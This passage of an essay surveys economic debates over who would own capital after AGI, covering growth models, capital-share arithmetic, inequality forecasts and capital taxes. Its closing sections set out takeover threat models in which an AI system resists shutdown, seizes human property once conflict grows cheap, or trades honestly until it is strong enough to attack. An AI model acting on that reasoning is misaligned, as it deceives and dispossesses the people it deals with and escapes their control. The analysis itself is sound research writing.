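| Two of them contradict each other | 0% |

Kulveit himself raises the last possibility. Some economists assume that AI is capital anyone can buy and replicate, and also that comparative advantage will keep human labour valuable. The first assumption makes the second much less likely.

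But several of his considerations are probably correlated. If people keep control of AI systems, those systems probably won't own much or spend for themselves, and states will probably go on enforcing property rights. If people lose control, all of that could stop being true at once. Copying is separate, because anyone with enough chips can run many instances of a model whether or not it is obedient. Persuasion is partly separate too, since an obedient AI could manipulate people for its owner. If the ten considerations fell into three independent groups, the analysis would have about a 22% chance of being right, and would still be worth having. The 60% is also only an illustration, and ten independent considerations at 90% each would give 35%.

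An economist can also reach a true conclusion from false assumptions. Suppose each wrong assumption reversed a yes-or-no answer, as Kulveit's definition suggests. Two wrong assumptions would then cancel out, and with ten independent assumptions, each 60% likely to be true, the answer would be right almost exactly half the time. Kulveit's complaint therefore stands, because such a forecast is no better than a coin toss. But a useless forecast that shares will keep their value is not evidence that they will lose it.

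The multiplication also counts against detailed predictions of ruin. In a comment reproduced in *Dos Capital*, Seb Krier writes that debates about the world after AGI pile up assumptions, any of which could change the prediction, and that people forget how fragile the result is. He compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

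### What economists think they can still predict

Hanson later responded to the idea that the future is unknowable by saying that physicists already know its outer limits. Andrew Cote had argued that anyone who forecasts a future of rockets, robots and solar collectors around stars is like someone in 1850 who expects every nation without coal to be poor. *Dos Capital* reports Hanson's reply that people know far more now than they did in 1850. He thinks it more likely than not that the speed of light will always limit travel and influence, that thermodynamics will limit how much work anyone can do, and that the main sources of usable energy are roughly the ones already known.

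Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes a calculation from Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. If growth continued at the last century's rates for another million years, the economy would grow by a factor of 10 to the power of 3,000, which seems physically impossible. Growth of 0.7% a year would be enough to reach that figure.

Mowshowitz agrees with Hanson here, although he thinks the economists are wrong about most of the rest. The limits support Rudolf's point that output will stay finite, but they don't show whether share ownership will determine who gets it, since physical limits such as the speed of light apply equally to shareholders and rogue AIs.

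The economist Brian Albrecht offered a more modest defence. He admitted that he had no good intuition about what would happen over a thousand years and across galaxies, so he thought it sensible to build from the basics. This approach has some merit, because other people can find the faulty step in a simple model more easily than in a hunch. Mowshowitz doubts that even "wealth" and "consumption" will mean anything similar by then. Kulveit would accept a narrow model if its author clearly marked where it applied, but he complains that the conditions disappear when people repeat the conclusion in summaries and tweets.

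Economists' caution about AI sometimes comes from their judgement rather than their models. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham imagines 100 million AI systems, each able to do any human job, whose number doubles every year. He counts them as labour in the standard formula. Doubling labour alone multiplies output by 2^(2/3), a rise of 59% (Cunningham's draft gives a third), and once capital catches up he expects output to roughly double each year. Yet he cites a survey in which experts expected only 1.5% of extra GDP growth from a "rapid" scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

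Cunningham also quotes the economist John Horton, who doubts that economists have much insight into very big questions. Horton observed that many of the best post-war economists judged the Soviet Union's future less accurately than ordinary members of the John Birch Society, a fiercely anti-communist American group. Horton still expects AI to be good for workers and consumers, because past technology mostly was.

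Anton Korinek relies less on the past. Kulveit calls him the central example of an economist who avoids the mistakes his essay describes. In a lecture at a workshop on the world after AGI in December 2025, Korinek based nearly all of his argument on scarcity. For most of history land was scarce, so the lords who controlled it had the power and an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. The industrial revolution made machines plentiful and left workers scarce, which is why people in rich countries now live about twenty times better than their ancestors. If a new server farm or robot can do the work, labour stops being scarce, and competition pushes wages down towards the cost of the machine.

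He predicted from this that automation would at first raise wages, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and that wages would later collapse. In one simulation wages began to fall when machines did about 80% of tasks, though he stressed that the figure depended on the parameters he had chosen. To gauge how fast an economy might grow, he suggested asking how long robots and server farms would take to double their own number. He doubted that software alone would produce very fast growth, since only 10–20% of the economy is purely cognitive work. He also rejected the rule, comforting to many economists, that technology always creates jobs. He said it had held for the past 200 years because people were the bottleneck.

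Most of this would still be true if AIs owned property, since any trader who wants more than it can have faces scarcity. In the 1998 debate, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly said that if several independent agents competed after a singularity, economic rationality would predict some of what they did, though he suspected there might be only one agent.

Korinek expects the greatest value to go to whatever becomes the next bottleneck, which he thought might be energy or certain rare earths. An investor who held shares in an AI company but no energy assets could miss those gains. He also said an economy could run perfectly well "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines", and that he had little to say about the risks of AI or about alignment. His prediction about which assets would become valuable therefore leaves open whether people would own them.

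### Why unfamiliar models are rare

Growiec, the economist behind the hardware and software model, wrote that he generally agreed with Kulveit. He said most of his colleagues take it for granted that AI will always be a tool that people control. Economics journals seldom publish work that assumes otherwise, he said, because reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and editors avoid risk. As a result, he said, economists can publish much more easily by making small changes to established models.

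Growiec and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on economic growth and the risk of human extinction from AI. Conference audiences received it well, but editors rejected it seven times without sending it to referees, and a journal about the future told the pair the topic was outside its scope. When another journal did send it out, one referee complained that the probabilities of catastrophe were subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec replied that there are no past cases of superhuman AI wiping out humanity from which to measure a rate. The paper's main result, that even a small risk justifies more spending on safety, did not depend on an exact probability.

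His account suggests that published economics gives too narrow a picture of what economists could model, and rejection by seven editors is weak evidence about whether a model is correct. But this is one author's experience, and another researcher told him that about ten papers on transformative AI had passed peer review after many rejections. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the main American network of academic economists, has commissioned a volume on the subject. Blogs, where much of the alternative work appears, have the opposite bias, because dramatic conclusions attract readers.

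### Whether ignorance favours either side

Someone who accepts Vinge's claim in full might say there is a 50% chance that today's shares will keep their value, because they either will or won't. But if they instead gave equal odds to the four cases of who might end up in control after AGI, the chance would be 25%, because shares keep their full value only in the case where existing law holds. Splitting one case into two would change the number again, so it depends on how they list the possibilities. "Nobody knows" therefore supports neither the prediction that AI shares will buy galaxies nor the prediction that they will be worthless.

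Uncertainty weighs against extreme predictions. For a share to buy a galaxy, the company must capture a great deal of value, the record of ownership must survive, the owner must not be talked out of the shares, and the state must not tax most of the gain. The prediction that shares will become worthless is also extreme, since a heavy tax, strong competition or AI systems that own most of the economy would all leave shareholders with something. Someone who was really unsure would put much of the probability on outcomes between these extremes.

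Someone who thinks economic reasoning fails across the transition would have trouble following confident advice about saving or investing. Musk's advice against saving makes sense only if savings will probably fail or stop mattering, and putting everything into AI shares makes sense only if ownership will probably last. Policy advice has the same weakness. In *Dos Capital*, Daniel Eth says he has no idea whether taxing wealth or consumption would be better after AGI, because the textbook argument for taxing consumption rests on assumptions that may not hold by then.

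## What growth models say about capital when machines do all the work

Under the assumptions that Kulveit questions, growth models give definite results about who would earn what. If courts keep enforcing ownership, the division of income between workers and owners of machines depends mainly on how easily machines can replace workers.

### How more machines change the capital share

Economists measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms raise the number of machines per worker by σ percent. When σ is 0.5, firms adjust little because each machine still needs someone to run it, while at σ = 2 they replace people readily.

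The usual production function with a constant σ is:

Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y, K and L are output, capital and labour as before, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets capital's weight. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the familiar one with fixed shares, such as K^(1/3) × L^(2/3).

In a competitive market each machine earns what one more machine would add to output, which is a × (Y/K)^(1 − ρ). Multiplying that by the number of machines and dividing by output gives the capital share, a × (K/Y)^ρ. The same steps give a labour share of (1 − a) × (L/Y)^ρ. Dividing the capital share by the labour share cancels Y:

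capital share ÷ labour share = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ

Adding machines lowers capital's share of income if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is below 1, and raises it if σ is above 1.

Suppose capital starts with one third of income, half as much as labour, and then grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio of capital income to labour income falls from 0.5 to 0.005, and capital's share of income falls to about 0.5%. At σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio rises tenfold to 5 and capital's share rises to about 83%. The table also gives total incomes as multiples of their starting level.

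| Elasticity σ | Output | Capital share | Owners' income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 0.5% | 0.02 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 83% | 40 times | 4.0 times |

Workers gain in every row of the table. At σ = 0.5, owners have a hundred times as many machines but earn 98% less from them, even though no one has taken any of their property. Secure property rights are therefore not enough to make capital valuable.

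A falling labour share can go with rising wages in real economies too. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share in the United States fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and proves that in a competitive economy more automation can raise wages while lowering labour's share. Wages could still fall if machines were close enough substitutes for workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) separates AI from ordinary machinery, and finds that more AI lowers labour's share once the elasticity of substitution between workers and AI passes 1, but lowers wages only once it passes about 3.

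### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* that, without strong redistribution, inequality grows from generation to generation until a war or a reckless heir interrupts it. Rich people save more of their income than others do and earn higher returns, so their fortunes grow faster. But this process requires σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, to be above 1. Otherwise, the rich lower their combined income by accumulating more capital.

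Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They compare capital to water in a desert. A few people who own all the oases can charge a great deal, but if they keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls faster than the quantity rises, which leaves the owners poorer and their customers richer.

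Several kinds of evidence suggest that capital has so far been a poor substitute for labour. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with the latest technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares of income, as expected if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1. Inventors have worked mostly on saving labour. If robots were equivalent to workers, a firm with 100 workers and 1,000 robots would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1% better as from making the workers 1% better, so the focus on labour suggests that machines were not equivalent to workers. And if machines could have multiplied without people, each invention would have permanently sped up growth, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate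 for centuries.

Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France in the mid-20th century, when capital was scarce relative to output and its share of income fell instead of rising. Trammell and Patel reply that both governments regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found the opposite pattern once he left out housing and adjusted for depreciation and prices.

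Even a well-measured historical elasticity may be a poor guide to AGI, because economists measured it while machines could do only some tasks, and AI would change which tasks machines can do. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the capital share approaches 100% whether tasks are easy or hard to substitute for one another. When they are hard to substitute, the remaining human tasks become more expensive, but machines take over tasks fast enough to outweigh this. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) doubts that the elasticity is stable at all. Its simulation also assumes a speed of automation, which the paper calls the largest real-world uncertainty.

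### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income went to capital, income would become about as unequal as capital ownership. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, according to Trammell and Patel. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If all Americans held their wealth as shares in one fund that owned all the capital, full automation would raise the US income coefficient to about 0.75.

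Trammell and Patel expect worse, because people own different kinds of assets. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and a cheap house doesn't help make chips, robots or electricity. Its land may be worth little too, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Companies own the capital that would earn more. The Gini coefficient for ownership of publicly traded stocks is over 0.9, with the richest 1% of households owning 54% of them and the poorest half owning 1%.

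If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality might settle at around 0.95. It would keep rising if some people saved more than others. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a fifth of its return. After a century the first family would be about 6 times as rich as the second. If the return were 50% a year, as it might be with robots building robots, it would be about 990 times as rich. Today, the first family's saving would eventually lower the return on capital and raise wages, which would limit the gap, but this would no longer happen if machines did all the work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* includes an extreme case in which a foreign owner who reinvests all its returns ends up buying the country's whole capital stock. This result depends on a closed economy,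 where the owner has nowhere else to spend the money.

Rich investors can also earn higher returns, because some investments are open only to them. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise to technology that outsiders cannot easily value and that owners don't want to describe in public. They point out that the sultan of Oman could invest in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but an American with an ordinary retirement account couldn't.

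That example is already out of date, since xAI reached the stock market as part of SpaceX in June 2026 (Tech Times, *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq*, 2026). Anthropic later set aside up to 20% of the shares in its own offering for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The wider point still holds, because by then Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion and its private backers had already captured the growth up to that value.

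Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster, because they had plenty of workers who became more productive as soon as they got modern equipment and methods. If machines did all the work, a country's income would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals could help a few countries, but natural resources bring in only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own about half of those in South Africa.

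Most young people build savings from wages, so they would face the same obstacle as poor countries. Their wealth would depend on what their parents chose to pass on, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to rely more on trusts that stop heirs from spending. In Patel's summary, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies.

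Trammell and Patel advise anyone outside that group to save early, invest in private AI companies and take unusual risks. They see no other way for these people to catch up, though most who tried it would go broke.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out what would happen to wages task by task. In his model, either a person or a computer with enough computing power ("compute") can do a task. AGI means that computers can do every task with a finite amount of compute, and he assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

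He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance probably isn't. As compute grows, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, because leaving any of it entirely to a fixed number of people would hold everything else back. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

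Y = A × (Q + H)

In these models, people and machines make each other more productive before AGI. After AGI, their contributions simply add up, so total output is the output from one unit of compute multiplied by the sum of the world's compute and the compute it would take to replace all the workers. An hour of work is therefore worth the compute it saves. If an AI system needed four chips for an hour to match an hour of an accountant's work, and each chip rented for $3 an hour, the accountant would earn $12 an hour however rich the economy became.

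Labour's share of output is then H ÷ (Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, and his lowest figure for a human brain is 10^15. Eight billion brains would together perform 8 × 10^24, so people would still supply almost all of the total. If compute doubled every year, it would match them after 13 years, and ten years after that labour's share would be about 0.1%. Brain operations are only a crude guide to the compute needed to replace a worker, but a better estimate would mostly change when labour's share becomes this small.

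People in supplementary jobs might keep them, but they would earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise employers would switch to machines. Total wages would still be higher than before AGI. Restrepo reasons that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much. The argument fails if the zone would need land or energy that the AI economy also needed, although he thinks AI would help expand the supply of both.

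In Restrepo's model, most income goes to owners of compute, who are not necessarily the owners of AI companies. He treats AGI as a recipe that everyone can use, so the recipe itself earns nothing.

### Could workers keep a large share?

Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) reports two ways the economist Garett Jones thinks the capital share could fall to zero even with very strong AGI. People might always need human labour for the things they want, and machines would then become nearly worthless as they multiplied. Or machines might imitate workers so cheaply that they became free, like air, and earned their owners nothing. The blog presents this as a thought experiment and concludes that it is premature to expect labour's share to fall to near zero.

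In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz objects to the free-machine case. If a perfect replacement for a worker cost nothing, the worker's wage would also fall to zero. Owners of machines would lose their income, but workers would not gain it.

Trammell examined a stronger case for lasting human labour in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a follow-up for the research organisation Forethought. Some goods, such as a concert by human musicians, require people by definition. He imagines consumers whose satisfaction is 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human-made ones. Machine-made goods can give up to ten times as much satisfaction in total, but each extra unit adds less than the last. With L fixed at 1, their share of spending falls from 91% when K is 1 to 48% when K is 5 and about 1% when K is 10, so people end up spending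 nearly all their money on human-made goods.

Trammell still expects labour's share of income to fall, mainly because inventors keep coming up with new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would one day receive almost all income, once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts, without foreseeing cars and smartphones. Although its maker controls the supply, Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth now because rivals kept adding new drinks. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy, so even a free concert by human performers would lose its audience if people could spend the evening on something much better.

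These are analogies, and Trammell grants that people may always prefer to watch human chess players. But arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of American GDP, so this preference would have to matter vastly more than it does now.

Labour income could also hold up for a while, as Korinek expects, because the last human tasks become more valuable. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income collapses only if the set of tasks left to people shrinks faster than the income from each remaining task grows. If those tasks shrank by 10% a year but the income from each rose by 12%, total labour income would still rise by almost 1% a year. Labour's share could still fall if the rest of the economy grew faster.

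### Albrecht's reply on growth and taxes

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise the capital share but thinks Trammell and Patel are too quick to conclude that it will reach 100%. For that to happen, capital must keep accumulating for ever, and people will keep adding to it only if the return stays high enough. Savers want perhaps 3% a year for delaying their spending. They must also recover the value their equipment loses, which he thinks could be 30% a year for AI hardware because better chips keep coming out. Each new machine would therefore have to earn 33% a year, however many machines already existed. If the return fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

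In the production function above, with σ = 2 and a starting capital share of one third, the return on a machine never falls below one third of its starting level. To stay above 33% a year for ever, it would have to start at about 99%, unless better technology kept raising it.

But chips lose value quickly because newer ones do more computing for the same money, which weakens Albrecht's argument. Even if the total value of all chips stopped growing, the amount of computing they did would keep rising, and in Restrepo's model that amount determines labour's share. Albrecht also says that labour would be worthless if machines could replace it perfectly, whereas Restrepo shows that people would still earn what it would cost to do their work with compute. The dispute matters less to shareholders than to workers, since even a capital share of 80% would be about twice the highest level usual in rich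 countries.

Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital, which they argue would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. The tax would have to be worldwide because robot factories could be built anywhere. A low-tax country that received all new investment would take about a decade to have twice as much capital as its rival if investors earned 5% a year, but no more than a year if they earned 100%.

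Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax on capital would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return and the government takes half. Machines must then earn 10% before tax, so firms install only the ones that do, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less. Savers can avoid the tax without a tax haven by spending their money instead of investing it. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more sharply firms cut back, so the conditions that would make capital grow explosively would also make a tax on it costly.

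This argument is strongest during the transition, while wages still matter, and Albrecht limits it to that period. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, but they would accept slower growth to limit inequality. Mowshowitz thinks Albrecht is judging the tax by whether it raises workers' incomes, when its purpose is to reduce the gap between rich and poor. A government could also pay the proceeds to workers. In the σ = 2 row of the table, 5% of the enlarged output is more than workers earned in total before the machines arrived, so even a tax that shrank the economy somewhat could leave them far better off. Trammell and Anson Ho have since compared ways to pay out the proceeds.

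### What the forecast takes for granted

Mowshowitz says that Trammell and Patel's conclusion is "basic math" if one grants all their premises, but that they leave the most doubtful ones unstated. These are that people remain the main owners of capital, that they invest sensibly even though AI systems could outthink them, and that the law respects their claims at any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. Trammell and Patel do state that they assume no heavy redistribution.

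He doubts that these conditions would hold at the same time, because he expects voters who still controlled the state to redistribute the most extreme fortunes long before anyone owned a galaxy. He also asks why AI systems would not own capital themselves, since the best returns would go to AIs told to seek them. Those AIs would end up with most property if the law let them keep it, and would find it hard to do business if it didn't.

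*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a middle case in which people and AI systems accumulate capital side by side. This lasts only as long as the AI respects human property, and even then the AI's share of the economy keeps growing while people's share shrinks.

### How new capital could swamp old capital

The blogger Beren makes the fullest version of this argument in *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which assumes that the transition is peaceful and that people own all the capital at the start. Most growth in a technological revolution comes from new kinds of capital. After AGI, these might include computing power, ownership of AI systems, and others that nobody can yet name. People who own the old kinds can keep every asset they have and still fall behind.

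Suppose the economy grows 30% a year for 20 years, reaching 190 times its original size. The table shows what happens to an investor who reinvests everything.

| Yearly return on the holding | Size after 20 years | Part of original share left |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 times | 1.4% |
| 15% | 16 times | 8.6% |
| 25% | 87 times | 46% |
| 30% | 190 times | 100% |

The 5% in the first row is an assumption, and the weak point of the argument. Trammell and Patel expect returns on capital to be very high after full automation, and an investor who owned a share of everything would roughly keep pace with the economy. They agree that the owner of a cheap house would fall behind. The outcome for savers therefore depends on whether they could buy the new capital early enough.

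Beren thinks index funds mostly couldn't capture the growth, because they hold companies that are already large, while much of the growth comes from new ones that may need little outside money. Some of the best new firms might never sell shares to the public. SpaceX's listing is a mild example. The Nasdaq 100 changed its rules to admit the company within a month, but the S&P 500 held off, according to Reuters' *SpaceX IPO sparks debate over index rules as AI giants reshape markets*. The three largest funds that track the S&P 500 manage $3.2 trillion, about five times as much as the largest funds that track the Nasdaq 100.

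Beren adds that owners never capture all the value their capital creates. If AI agents traded for themselves, no owner could know exactly how much each agent would pay to use a machine, so the agents would keep some of the gains and reinvest them. If the original owners lost 1% of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they would have 37% of it left after 100 rounds. If they lost half each round, which Beren considers closer to the historical record, they would have 0.1% left after ten. Faster growth would make the rounds more frequent.

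This second argument assumes that AI agents can keep what they earn. If the law treated every AI as someone's property, its earnings would belong to its owner, and wealth would shift from today's investors to the founders of new companies. Humanity's share would stay at 100% while a particular saver's share fell. One reader replied that well-aligned AI would remove the information gap, because people's own AI systems would bargain for them as skilfully as the independent ones did.

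People might also control less than they legally owned. Investors already know far less about a company than its managers do, and Beren expects the gap to widen when the managers are AI systems working faster than any shareholder can follow. He still thinks people would probably live much better than they do now, even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero. If the investor who paid $8,300 for Anthropic shares earned only 5% a year, they would have about $22,000 after 20 years, and most goods might well be far cheaper. But their share of the economy would have fallen to about a seventieth of what it was, which would matter if they had bought the shares to gain some say over the future.

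## Whether AI systems with their own goals would respect human property

Growth models assume that property rights are enforced, but an AI system with its own goals and enough power to pursue them might take people's machines instead of buying them. Whether it did so would depend largely on what it stood to lose.

### Why a far stronger party might ignore ownership

In January 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen argued against the idea that OpenAI shares would one day buy moons and galaxies. He said that ownership depends on enforcement, and that people routinely ignore ownership records even now. An AI much smarter and more powerful than any government, he argued, would overthrow the force behind those records and would then not be bound by them. Lermen expects that nothing would change if a company's board showed such a system a paper proving that the board controlled it.

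He asks readers to imagine the system's choice. It could keep the universe and use it as it preferred, or it could give it to people, do whatever they asked and perhaps be replaced by a newer system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for more than two decades, made the same point by comparing a legal claim against a superintelligence to a handwritten note claiming ownership of the sea.

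Having many AI systems might not protect human property. Lermen grants that the systems could find it better to recognise one another's claims than to fight, as countries often do. But people would not be included in that arrangement, much as people who buy and sell land ignore the territory that dogs have marked on its trees.

Lermen also shares Kulveit's worry about persuasion, because a system that followed every contract exactly might still talk people into signing bad ones. A person who lost 3% of their wealth in each deal would have about 22% left after 50 deals.

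One reader objected that everything depends on how a system is misaligned. Lermen's choice between keeping the universe and giving it away is easy only for a system that wants as much as possible of something. Scott Alexander replied that developers might instead succeed in making AI follow their written rules, including a rule against breaking the law, and that the people who write the rules would then matter most. Lermen's argument is strongest for a system so powerful that it loses nothing by taking things. It applies less to the years before any system reaches that point, or to systems that need something from others.

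### One law for everyone

Robin Hanson made the opposite case in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*, which answered people who thought it vital that future robots have the right values. He pointed out that someone who had to emigrate would look for a country where they could earn a living, buy what they liked cheaply and not worry about robbery, rather than choose one by reading surveys of its citizens' opinions.

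Hanson thought that while robots were about as capable as people, people should want them to be productive and law-abiding, and need not care much what they wanted. Once robots were vastly more capable, people would be like pensioners living abroad, with little to sell and mainly needing the locals to respect their property. If the robots kept the peace with people under the same law that they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings, though the world would be very strange.

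With the remark about dogs, Lermen denies that people and AI systems would share one law. Hanson's pensioners are safe because the country they retire to would find it awkward to have separate rules for their houses and those of locals. It might be easy for AI systems to have separate rules for people. Defenders of Hanson's view therefore need a reason why powerful systems would keep people under the same law as themselves, and they have offered two, the gains from trade and the fear of setting a precedent.

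### How trade could make peace pay

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, developed the argument from trade. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the rights companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The proposal is for systems of moderate power. Legal rights would change little for a weaker system, which people can simply switch off, or for a much stronger one, which could defeat everybody at almost no risk.

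Under present law an AI system belongs to its developer. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the developer gains by shutting the system down. A system that could foresee this would have reason to resist. Because police and governments would side with the owner, it would also have reason to act against people in general. Salib and Goldstein model the situation with the payoffs below. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell, and "attack" means trying to disable the other side permanently.

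| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and people face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. They would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to destroy it.

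If the only protection for AI systems were a ban on deleting them, people could still make the systems work entirely for human purposes. People would then choose between exploiting an AI and leaving it alone.

| | People exploit the AI | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI now does better by obeying than by attacking when people exploit it, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. This produces a peace of sorts, but only for some payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people and an obedient AI would have only 3,999 to share. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so no division would satisfy both. For the peace to hold, the AI would also have to believe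 that people would keep a promise that cost them money every day.

Contracts avoid this problem because both sides gain from them. Salib and Goldstein show this with an ordinary sale, in which the buyer's payoff comes first.

| What happens | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Seller delivers, buyer doesn't pay | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
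| Both perform | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Without a court to enforce deals, each side does best by cheating, so neither trades. A court makes cheating unprofitable, so both sides keep their word. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time and use that time for its own purposes. An ordinary court can enforce each small sale like this, but it couldn't enforce a single contract not to go to war, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack.

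Unlike an attack, which happens once, trade can go on indefinitely. Each completed sale brings each side 3, so after 1,667 sales each has 5,001, more than a surprise attack would have brought.

| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | 0, 5,000 | over 5,000, over 5,000 |

Attacking is now the best choice only for a side that expects to be attacked, so peace also requires trust. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are too weak to demand them, as evidence that people mean to cooperate.

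The model makes peace look easier than it is. It sets the attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when the attack comes. An AI that had earned 3,000 from a thousand sales and then attacked would still finish with 5,000, though in reality it would presumably keep the 3,000 as well. The model also treats income in the distant future as worth as much as income today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would just mean more rounds of trade, but that holds only for a very patient trader. If each round counts for 5% less than the one before, an endless series of 3s is worth only 60, compared with 5,000 for attacking.

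For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the AI would have to discount by less than 0.06% a round. If a round lasted a day, the AI could discount by about 20% a year, so it would not need to be especially patient. If a round lasted a year, hardly any trader would be patient enough. In their appendix, Salib and Goldstein set trade at 4 per round and the prize at 10, and trade is then worth more than the prize even at a discount of a third per round. So the result depends on how large the prize is compared with the trade that an attack would end.

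### What happens as conflict gets cheaper

Suppose trade with people is worth 1 per period to an AI system that discounts the future by a factor of 0.95 per period. Trading forever is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20. If the system could instead seize human assets worth 50 to it, it would gain more from seizure than from trade as long as it lost less than 30 in the conflict.

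| Cost of conflict | Net gain from seizing | Value of trading for ever | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 20 | Trade |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | Seize |
| 5 | 45 | 20 | Seize |

The AI's goals and its view of human property are the same in every row. Only the downsides of conflict change, and they would shrink as the AI gained power. They include the resources used for weapons, the risk of losing, and the destruction of chips and power stations, some of which people might wreck deliberately to keep them from the winner. A system with better weapons, more hidden copies of itself and better protection against sabotage would face less of each.

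An AI that expected to grow stronger would also have a reason to wait before attacking. Suppose conflict would cost it 40 now but only 5 in ten periods. Ten periods of trade are worth about 8 today, and the later seizure, worth 45 when it happens, is worth about 27 today. The total of 35 exceeds the 20 from permanent peace and the 10 from an immediate attack, so the AI would trade honestly for ten periods and then attack. Until the attack, its behaviour would look exactly like a lasting commitment to property rights.

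People could work this out too, and might attack while they still had the advantage. Salib and Goldstein call this danger the Thucydides trap. They want the law to deny AI systems some rights, including the rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would also ban the systems from buying weapons or political influence, and would base penalties on how much power a violation brought rather than on the harm done so far. These rules would work only if officials could detect violations by systems that might be smarter than they are.

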